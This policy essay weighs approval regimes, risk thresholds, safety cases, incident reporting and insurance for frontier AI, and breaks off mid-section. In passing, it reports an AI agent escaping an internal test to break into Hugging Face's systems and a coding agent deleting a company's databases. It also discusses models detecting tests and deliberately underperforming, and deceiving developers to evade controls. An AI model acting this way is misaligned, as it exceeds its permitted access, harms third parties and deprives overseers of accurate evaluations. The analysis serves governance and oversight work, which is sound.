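OpenAI's arrangements with outside evaluators show how much can depend on the contract. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give them the same access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but said the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

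OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objected that evaluators could talk freely only to approved employees and could not read the company's internal messages (HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

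Von Arx's objection is strong, given what happened at Boeing. The Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA could learn of MCAS's danger from the inside, but their careers depended on Boeing. OpenAI's evaluators are freer to report a danger but less likely to hear about it. Federal examiners with full access and government salaries would avoid both problems, if the government could hire enough of them.

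### Whether approval suits frontier AI

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether the conditions that make drug approval work also exist in AI. They found several mismatches but said that none makes approval impossible.

Drug regulators approve a particular molecule, and patients take the same pill that was tested in the trial. An AI model changes after its release. The developer or a customer can train it further, or connect it to software that lets it do new things. If every change needed approval, regulators would receive more applications than they could handle. If none did, modified versions might soon replace the one that was approved. Reports of harm would also be harder to combine, because they would concern different versions.

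Aviation offers the best precedent for handling changes to AI models, since the FAA has for decades approved modified aircraft by asking whether each change is significant. Anthropic's framework applies a similar test, requiring a company to publish a new assessment when a model becomes materially more capable or its safeguards materially weaker. This could work for changes made by the developer, but it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, because outsiders who remove the safeguards will not apply for approval.

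Deep uncertainty about the harms is a more serious problem. Drug reviewers know where to look for most dangers, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. For AI, nobody can list all the possible harms or assign probabilities to them. Testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Training might also teach a model to behave better in tests than it does in use.

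Supporters of approval can reply that drug regulators did not start with this knowledge either. Carpenter and Ezell themselves note that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology and experimental methods. Requiring tests gives companies a reason to improve them, and a regulator can start with a few risks that experts already know how to test for, as Anthropic proposes. That is a good argument for starting, but an early approval would show only that a model had passed the available tests for a few dangers, which is much less than a type certificate shows.

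AI's harms can also spread well beyond the user. A drug mainly endangers the patient who takes it, and a trial can measure that danger by giving the drug to volunteers. No trial can measure the risk that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon, which could harm people who have never used the model.

Other regulators do protect bystanders. The FAA requires insurance for rocket launches based on simulations of falling debris, without waiting for an accident. Harm to bystanders also strengthens the case for reviewing models before release. Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, whereas the FDA can order a drug off the market.

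Approval also requires the regulator to know what companies are doing. Carpenter and Ezell point out that over 60,000 people examine American banks for the government, and nothing comparable exists for AI. It helps that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners can notice it. Noticing it gets harder if training needs less computing power in future.

### Models that only their developers use

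A rule that applies only to releases would not cover some of the most dangerous models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least one of the models involved was unreleased.

Two days later, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down AI systems after dangerous incidents. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so as written it might not apply to the incident that prompted it.

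The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's November outline would both cover internal use. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of advocacy groups demanded the same coverage and insisted that the government, not the companies, set the standards (ARI, 2026).

The FDA requires much less evidence before a drug's first human trial than before its sale. An AI regulator could likewise let a company test a new model in isolation, then require a short review before employees used it for ordinary work and a fuller one before release. This would address an objection companies may raise, that they can't test a model without running it.

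Enforcement would be harder than in medicine, where a trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients. *Certified Safe* lists secret internal use of a model among the main threats to its scheme. Examiners inside the company and whistleblower protections would help, but the company could still understate how much of its research a new model was doing.

### The cost of delay

Critics of the FDA argue that slow approval causes deaths, and delaying an AI model's release could also do harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI gives defenders of computer systems a temporary advantage over attackers. A month's delay would shorten that advantage if criminals had models that no regulator had reviewed.

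Most of the proposed delays are short. If a company finishes a new model every four months and each one waits 30 days for review, users get every model a month late, but the company still finishes three a year. Users can also keep using the previous model during the review, while a patient waiting for the first effective drug may have no other treatment.

A delay before internal use would have a larger effect, because AI companies use each model to help build the next. Amodei has suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could do that work. If each generation takes six months and a 90-day wait extends that to nine months, a company that could do nothing useful during the wait would complete four generations in three years instead of six. Amodei intends the slowdown to give safety work time to keep up.

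These estimates assume that the regulator meets its deadlines. American drug reviews sped up only after user fees paid for more staff. An AI regulator would also compete with some of the richest companies in the world for specialists.

### Competition and political favouritism

Regulation can protect established companies by adding costs that small rivals can't afford. Amodei and Hassabis both helped found companies that could easily pay for reviews, which is a reason to examine their proposals closely. Anthropic's financial thresholds would exempt most start-ups, and Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. However, under Anthropic's thresholds, a small company with a dangerous model would also avoid review.

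Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with only a few large companies, because a regulator can keep track of them. A government that wanted both strict review and many competitors would need a much larger agency. *Certified Safe* mentions subsidies to help smaller companies comply.

Political discretion is a more immediate concern, because an official who can block a model can favour an ally or punish a critic. The FDA's priority vouchers have shown how closely a review programme can become tied to a president's other aims. Anthropic proposes requiring the agency to apply the same standards to every model of similar ability and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. Aviation law goes further by requiring the FAA to issue a certificate when a design meets the published rules. An AI law could do the same, but only once the rules were specific enough for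 a company to know whether it had met them. Until then, a regulator will have to use its judgement, and court review is probably a better safeguard than forbidding it to assess risks itself.

### Stricter rules for AI and looser ones for drugs

In the essay that calls for an FAA for AI, Amodei also asks drug regulators to move faster. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, with larger benefits and fewer side effects. He says the FDA and the EMA assume that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe, which is partly why a drug takes seven or eight years to get through the process. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, to use data in place of some patients in comparison groups, and to approve more drugs on surrogate endpoints.

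He explains the difference by saying that AI itself creates new dangers quickly, while drug regulators may be too slow to keep up with its benefits. The two positions are consistent because, as Montazerhodjat and Lo's model shows, a regulator should ask for less proof if new drugs do work more often.

But someone has to show that the chance has risen. So far the drug regulators' pessimism has been accurate, since the great majority of drugs that enter human trials still fail. If AI lowers that failure rate, trials will show it, and regulators can relax their demands as the evidence comes in. Amodei's plan to develop standards now for accepting AI methods is sensible if those standards require comparison with real trial results.

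His support for surrogate endpoints is harder to defend. He considers them particularly important for ageing and for diseases that destroy brain cells, such as Alzheimer's. Aducanumab won approval on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, and nobody established whether it helped patients.

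## Proposals to apply risk limits, safety cases and incident investigation to AI

An AI regulator could borrow several methods from aviation and nuclear power, even without the power to block a model. Some researchers want numerical limits on risk, like the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. A limit is useful only if someone can estimate the risk well enough to tell whether a model meets it.

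### Limits on risk and limits on ability

AI companies' own limits mostly concern what a model can do. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards once a model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this kind of limit a capability threshold. A risk threshold instead limits the chance of a given amount of harm, so it also depends on who can use the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

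British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if its chance of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. Between these thresholds, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

A risk threshold is defined in terms of the harm that people care about, and it lets a regulator treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently. A company that sets one in advance also can't decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the company then has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest making that harder by having different experts estimate different steps leading to the harm. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds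 when deciding whether to release a model.

### One estimate, step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. Their most fully explained example is ransomware gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, then steal and lock their files. They first estimated the yearly damage without AI:

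10 gangs × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

| Input | Value | Measured | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | Membership of one large ransomware operation; the share of break-ins that use software flaws (29%) | The number of ransomware criminals worldwide, and how many work in gangs of this kind |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | Some counts of successful attacks | The number of failed attacks |
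| Chance of success | 6.4% | Scattered figures, such as how often backups fail | The probability of each of nine steps |
| Damage per successful attack | $815,000 | Victims' recovery costs; the share who pay a ransom (30%) | The average ransom, adjusted using older data |

The number of attacks is the weakest input, because gangs don't publish their failed attacks. The researchers estimated 150 attacks a year from the staff time each one takes, 350 from the number of known successes, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payment to stay motivated. They settled on 200. The estimate of 350 already assumes that about 10% of attacks succeed, so it isn't independent of the next input.

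The estimated chance of success, 6.4%, is the product of nine probabilities, including 60% for getting into the network and 50% for running malicious code there. Small errors compound when multiplied. If each probability were a tenth higher (60% becoming 66%, for example), the chance of success would be 15%.

The researchers had one useful check on their assumptions, which imply about $600 million a year in ransoms when applied to all ransomware criminals. A firm that tracks cryptocurrency payments counted $813 million in 2024. This is reassuring about the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage.

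To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each input would change if criminals had a model able to solve particular hacking problems. They also had a language model answer as five imaginary experts. The human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of gangs. One apparently ignored the value without AI and gave a figure one-third as large.

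Based on the simulated experts' answers, the most likely yearly damage for the best models of late 2025 was around $103 million, with a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases. If a regulator had limited damage from this kind of attack to $500 million a year, the estimate could not have shown whether those models met the limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

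Later work still relies on guesswork. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express companies' different thresholds as expected harm. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and made their own assumptions about how much AI would add. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores possible routes to catastrophe but offers no calibrated way to turn the scores into a probability.

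The most usable proposal from Anterola and colleagues is to require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. No model released before 2026 had done so. In ten attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice and Anthropic's Mythos Preview six times. This capability threshold doesn't depend on the paper's damage estimates and worked better than they did, which supports the advice of Koessler and colleagues.

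### What AI estimates lack

Aircraft engineers calculate a failure rate from tested parts, but frontier AI has no equivalent of those parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that engineers can specify and bound the possible failures of a reactor or aircraft much better than anyone can for a general-purpose model.

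The harm also depends on people who adapt. Unlike a valve, a criminal may respond to a better defence by choosing another method or victim, so last year's success rate can be a poor guide to this year's.

Records of past incidents often don't show whether AI played a part. As criminals use AI more, researchers will also run out of attacks made without AI to use for comparison. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers may then be able to measure AI's contribution only by testing how much a model helps volunteers.

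Another problem is that the inputs are related. A better model might help an attacker with several steps at once, much as one water leak can disable two flight computers. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that could be related this way, but most current risk models assume that none are. Murray and colleagues partly avoided the problem by asking experts to estimate each step assuming the previous one had succeeded.

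### How a safety case works

A developer that can't calculate a reliable probability of harm can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to British nuclear regulation in 1965. Britain also required them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

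Under a safety case approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how it will meet it. This could suit AI, which has few detailed standards. But it puts a heavy burden on the regulator's staff, who have to judge a different argument each time instead of checking compliance with a rule.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out how a developer could argue that a model can't give dangerous help to hackers. The argument starts with a broad claim and narrows it until a test can support it:

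- The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
- It can't help a technical person without security training to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in the field could.
- It performs poorly on practice problems that require the same skills.
- Its test scores, alone and with human help, are no better than an apprentice's.

Evidence directly supports the last claim. Each step up the list also needs an argument, for example that the practice problems are a fair substitute for real hacking. The developer also lists defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. For example, a low score proves little if real infrastructure is easier to attack than the practice problems.

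The template starts with the easiest harmful uses because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This approach can't cover entirely new kinds of attack, so the template relies on the developer to watch for them after release and respond. That won't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't withdraw it.

The template outlines the structure of such an argument without showing that any particular model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains a similar sketch, with a warning that a case built this way might not be sufficient or sound. The argument also stops working when models improve. After the 2026 results on the simulated network attack, a developer of a leading model would instead have to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse or that the model reliably refuses to help, both of which are harder to establish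 than a low test score.

### How a safety case can go wrong

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't give it enough help or computing power. On the simulated network attack, models made up to 59% more progress when testers let them process ten times as much text, and the improvement had not levelled off. A criminal with a larger budget than the testers might therefore succeed with a model that failed their tests.

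A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all 10 attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 26%. Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5% for models that failed all of 10 or 15 attempts, but that is too few attempts to establish such a low rate.

A model might also detect that it is being tested, a concern that experts raised at the workshop. It could then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or score below its ability on a test of a dangerous skill. Arguments based on inability are especially vulnerable to this because they treat a low score as the limit of the model's ability. More tests of the same kind won't help if the model detects those too.

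Finally, people may write the argument to support a conclusion they have already reached. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision without improving it. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases are at risk of this because they mostly justify releasing a model that the developer has already built. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, not simply because it passed its final tests. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to begin before training, influence how the developer builds the model, and continue until the model is retired.

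Starting the safety case earlier would help, but the developer would still be writing the case for its own product. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS began during design, but it relied on a convenient assumption about how quickly pilots would react. Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers should also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but without a risk case the reviewers would still have a one-sided document. A regulator would at least need its own staff to look for defeaters that the developer had left out.

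### What developers publish

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety policies, but outsiders can't easily compare the companies' documents. In the policies that Anterola and colleagues examined in July 2026, Google DeepMind's limit on hacking ability depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's limit without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for cyberattacks.

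Test results are also hard to compare. On OpenAI's own version of CyberGym, a test that uses real software flaws, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of the tasks. The best result Anterola and colleagues cite for the full set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%. The choice of tasks and the testing software may explain much of the difference, but a reader who saw only one of these scores would get a very different idea of the danger from a reader who saw only the other.

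Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law that would require public reports. A company would write its own report and decide what to remove for security or commercial reasons. The proposed annual audit would check whether the company had followed its own safety policy, not whether its report was complete. Khan suggests a standard list of contents and a confidential, uncut version for the regulator. This would demand less than the FDA already does of drug companies, which give it data on individual patients.

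### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages, much as drug companies give a drug to a few dozen volunteers before thousands of patients. It might start with its own staff, then give selected organisations access, then sell access to anyone. It would publish the weights last, if at all, because it can't undo their publication.

In a June 2026 order, President Trump set up a voluntary government review of AI models. Officials ask to examine a model before "trusted partners" receive it if its hacking ability meets a secret threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order has no public criteria for choosing these partners, and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

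Limiting access to a model reduces its exposure to misuse. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that a model with serious hacking ability would need about 1.5% of the exposure of a publicly available one to keep the expected extra damage below $1 billion a year. Nobody has shown that identity checks and monitoring can achieve this. To find out, auditors would need to know how often impostors pass the checks and how often users get around the safeguards.

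But a developer learns much less from a limited release than a drug company learns from a clinical trial. Trial patients have the disease the drug is meant to treat, whereas developers choose early users because they are unlikely to misuse the model, so those users' good behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals would do. If one user in a million would try to build a biological weapon, even a random sample of 10,000 users would have only a 1% chance of including such a person.

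A limited release also has no comparison group, and most people the model could harm haven't agreed to take part. The closest counterpart to a controlled trial is an experiment where some volunteers attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous task with the model and others attempt it without. Limited release is more useful for giving defenders a head start, a benefit that drug trials don't offer. If the companies that run power grids and hospitals get a model first, they can use it to find and fix weaknesses before criminals have it.

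### What California requires companies to report

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. As enacted, it gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond.

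The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers stolen weights or loss of control over a model, but only if this kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

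Most near misses therefore fall outside the law. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models would have qualified only if it met the conditions on deception. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, must tell the FAA about a dangerous defect even if nobody has been hurt. A wider definition would bring in more warnings but would be harder to write. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

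SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the aim as letting companies design their own precautions while the government collects evidence and checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The approach makes sense while so little is known, but a company can comply by writing an undemanding policy and following it.

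California's first public summary of the incident reports isn't due until 2027. Some incidents are already public, and Ziosi notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. For catastrophic risks, though, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that real-world exposure has been limited and that the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments.

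### Confidential reports and an investigation board

An AI version of NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots could take reports from engineers who notice that a model is evading its controls or that someone has switched off a safeguard. Like the aviation system, it would need to be separate from the regulator and protect people who report honest mistakes.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. NASA receives reports from pilots across the industry, but Khan counts only about five frontier AI companies in the United States. A description of an unusual failure could identify the company, and perhaps the team, even without names. The organisation collecting the reports could wait to publish until it had several similar ones, but not if the danger were urgent.

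Proposals for an AI investigation board date back to at least 2016, when the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled partly on the NTSB. In 2022 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry, to study major cyberattacks. It had no power to compel companies to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI board would need more secure independence and the power to compel evidence, since the developer would hold nearly all of it.

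AI investigators would have an advantage over plane crash investigators because they could run the same model again with the same inputs, changing one thing at a time to see what caused the failure. This would require the developer to keep the exact version of the model, the software connected to it and a record of what the model did. Those records may contain users' private conversations, so a law would have to specify how long companies keep them and who may read them.

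## How AI risks are insured now, and proposals for compulsory cover

Most insurance that might pay for harm done by AI comes from ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. If a company's chatbot defames someone, the company's general liability policy may cover the claim because it doesn't exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. Insurers mostly set premiums for these policies without considering AI, and many now want the option of excluding it.

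### Exclusions in ordinary policies

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that much of the American market uses. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a company's products and completed work. ISO is also considering exclusions for AI agents, which act on their own rather than just producing text.

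Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, so a customer might lose its cover just because the person suing it alleges that AI was involved. But if a definition of AI is loose enough to include predictive text, a customer can argue that it is ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguous policies against the insurer.

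By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

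An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, told reporters that it adopts ISO's forms automatically and has no current plans to apply the AI exclusion. Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to look elsewhere for cover if they impose such exclusions. Insurers have mostly obtained permission to exclude AI risks without yet doing so, although CSIS argues that they are already regulating AI "by withdrawal".

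Cyber insurers, by contrast, have tended to add wording that confirms AI is covered, though the amounts can be small. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that would pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also describes a coding agent that deleted a software company's databases in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent used valid credentials, so a policy that covers only losses caused by an intruder might not pay.

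### Specialist AI policies

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. The table gives the highest limits they have announced for one customer.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, a large reinsurer | A model that performs worse than an agreed standard | $50 million |
| Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
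| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also backed by the Lloyd's market | Harm caused by AI agents | $50 million |

Munich Re has sold insurance against AI errors since 2018. It agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays if the model does worse. Suppose a bank uses a model to check 100,000 mortgage applications a year, with an agreed error rate of 2%. If the model gets 3% wrong, it makes 1,000 more errors than agreed, and at $500 for each extra error the bank would receive $500,000. The insurer can test the model beforehand, and both sides can count the mistakes afterwards. Ordinary AI products are therefore fairly easy to insure, but these tests and counts are little help in estimating the chance of a disaster.

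In January 2026, Testudo, another company that works through Lloyd's, began selling cover for lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI. A legal claim triggers the policy, so the insurer doesn't have to measure the model's performance.

AIUC sells insurance alongside AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. To be certified, a company has to pass an outside audit and technical tests of its agent. AIUC's customers include the voice-software company ElevenLabs. The Hartford boiler company similarly inspected the boilers it insured, but faults in an agent can be harder to find than a crack in a boiler. An agent may pass every test and still fail when a user asks for something the testers didn't think of, or when its developer replaces the underlying model.

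Specialist policies also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which might rule out almost any product built on a large language model. Insurers publish little about their prices or the claims they have paid, so outsiders can't tell whether customers with better safeguards pay less.

To show how hard these policies are to price, CSIS compares a C$812 loss over an Air Canada chatbot with a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because these are different kinds of claim and an insurer can price them separately. Many losses from one cause are harder to handle. If an insurer sold 10,000 policies that each paid up to $500,000, and a fault in one widely used model affected every customer, the insurer could owe up to $5 billion. An Aon executive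 said insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake.

### What frontier developers carry

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. According to Insurance Journal (2025), another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Either amount is small compared with the claims that developers face. Anthropic's settlement with authors, whose books it allegedly used to train its models, was $1.5 billion. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for it. Anthropic had paid $300 million by the end of 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Music publishers, news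 organisations and other authors are also suing.

The largest developers could afford far more insurance than anyone will sell them. Testudo's chief executive said billions of dollars of cover for these liabilities "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In the registration statement for its share sale, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, might lack enough capacity after a catastrophe, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a document, but brokers and insurers say much the same.

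OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore looked at insuring themselves, either by setting aside investors' money or through a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to cover its own risks. A captive can buy reinsurance, but its owner still bears any risk it keeps. A captive also provides no outside opinion on whether its owner is being careful.

For now, Anthropic can pay most claims itself. It had $131 billion on hand, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so its settlement with authors was little more than 1% of that. But it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and a disaster that scared off investors could leave it unable to pay both its suppliers and the victims.

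Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $100,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a model's mistake could recover at most $100,000. Developers make an exception for copyright and similar claims against their customers, which they promise to cover.

A contract can't limit claims by outsiders such as Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's test agent broke into in July 2026. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, suggests that the victim of such an attack could probably claim on its own cyber insurance, because typical policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The developer is in a weaker position, because its cyber policy doesn't automatically cover attacks on others and its professional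 liability policy generally requires somebody to allege that the company did something wrong.

### A nuclear-style scheme

Several proposals would require AI developers to buy insurance. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for compulsory insurance modelled on nuclear power. Trout worked out a version in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). It would apply to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be liable even if it had been careful, and victims could claim only against the developer, not its customers. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

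Making the developer alone liable would help insurers see where their risks were concentrated, because they could examine a few developers closely instead of trying to find the same model in thousands of customers' businesses. A premium set by an insurer might also correct for developers' overconfidence. If five companies can build equally dangerous models and each judges the danger for itself, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to release first. An insurer that examined all five would be less likely to share that company's optimism.

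The main objection is that AI has no obvious equivalent of a reactor accident. CSIS points out that a reactor accident happens at one known site, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A scheme limited to catastrophes would avoid many of these disputes. An agent shutting down a power grid would be fairly easy to recognise as an incident, but it would be much harder to decide whether a year of bad medical advice was one event or 50,000 ordinary mistakes.

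Developers might also share losses, as reactor owners do. If the five or so American frontier companies had to provide the same $15 billion as the owners of the country's 95 reactors, each would owe about $3 billion, which Anthropic could pay more than 40 times over. Together, developers could therefore cover much larger losses than reactor owners do. But an AI catastrophe might make investors abandon the whole industry, leaving all the companies poorer just when they had to pay.

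*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies jointly own an insurer. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. Dattani co-founded AIUC, so he has a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance. Members would know more about frontier models than any outside underwriter, but five competitors might agree on standards that were comfortable for all of them. The scheme would probably put little pressure on the member with the worst safety record unless each member's premium depended on its own record.

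### The state as insurer

Trout's other 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government promise to cover disasters too large for any private scheme and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Unlike a limit on liability, the fee would give the developer a financial reason to prevent even the largest disasters.

Since nobody has data on such disasters, the government would survey experts, including people who work for the developers. The fee would depend heavily on which experts the government believed. For $900 billion of cover, the expected loss is $90 million a year if the annual chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, and $9 billion a year if it is 1 in 100.

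Trout would discourage dishonest answers with a method called Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts the others' answers. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, each expert then does best by answering honestly, as long as the others do too. But the payment would have to outweigh an employee's interest in keeping the employer's fee low, and honest experts can still all be wrong.

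CSIS prefers a government backstop like the one Congress created in 2002 for terrorism insurance, under which the government shares insurers' losses after a large attack. The government would pay only after the industry had covered losses up to a set amount. Such a scheme might persuade insurers to offer more cover. However, the terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance, and an AI scheme that did the same would give developers no financial reason to reduce the risk the government took on. Companies would also have good reason to lobby for the cheap cover to continue, as with airline war cover after 2001.

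### Weil's proposal, with numbers

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants to use lawsuits over smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of larger ones. His proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), responds to two problems. A company can't pay damages greater than its assets, and a court can't make anyone pay if the disaster destroys the legal system.

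Suppose a developer can pay at most $100 billion, and its models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster:

- Expected harm: $1 trillion × 0.001 = $1 billion a year
- Developer's expected payment: $100 billion × 0.001 = $100 million a year
- Harm that nobody charges it for: $900 million a year

Weil would recover the missing $900 million through punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation for the victim's losses. Courts would award them in near misses, where a model did limited harm for a reason that could also have led to a disaster. If the same weakness had a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing a near miss with $50 million of damage, the court would have to add $900 million ÷ 0.05, or $18 billion, to the award each time.

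The extra damages change which precautions are worth buying. A $300 million safety measure that halved the yearly chance of both the near miss and the disaster would save the developer only about $51 million a year under ordinary liability. With the extra damages, it would save about $501 million a year, so it would pay for itself within a year.

The amount depends on how often near misses happen:

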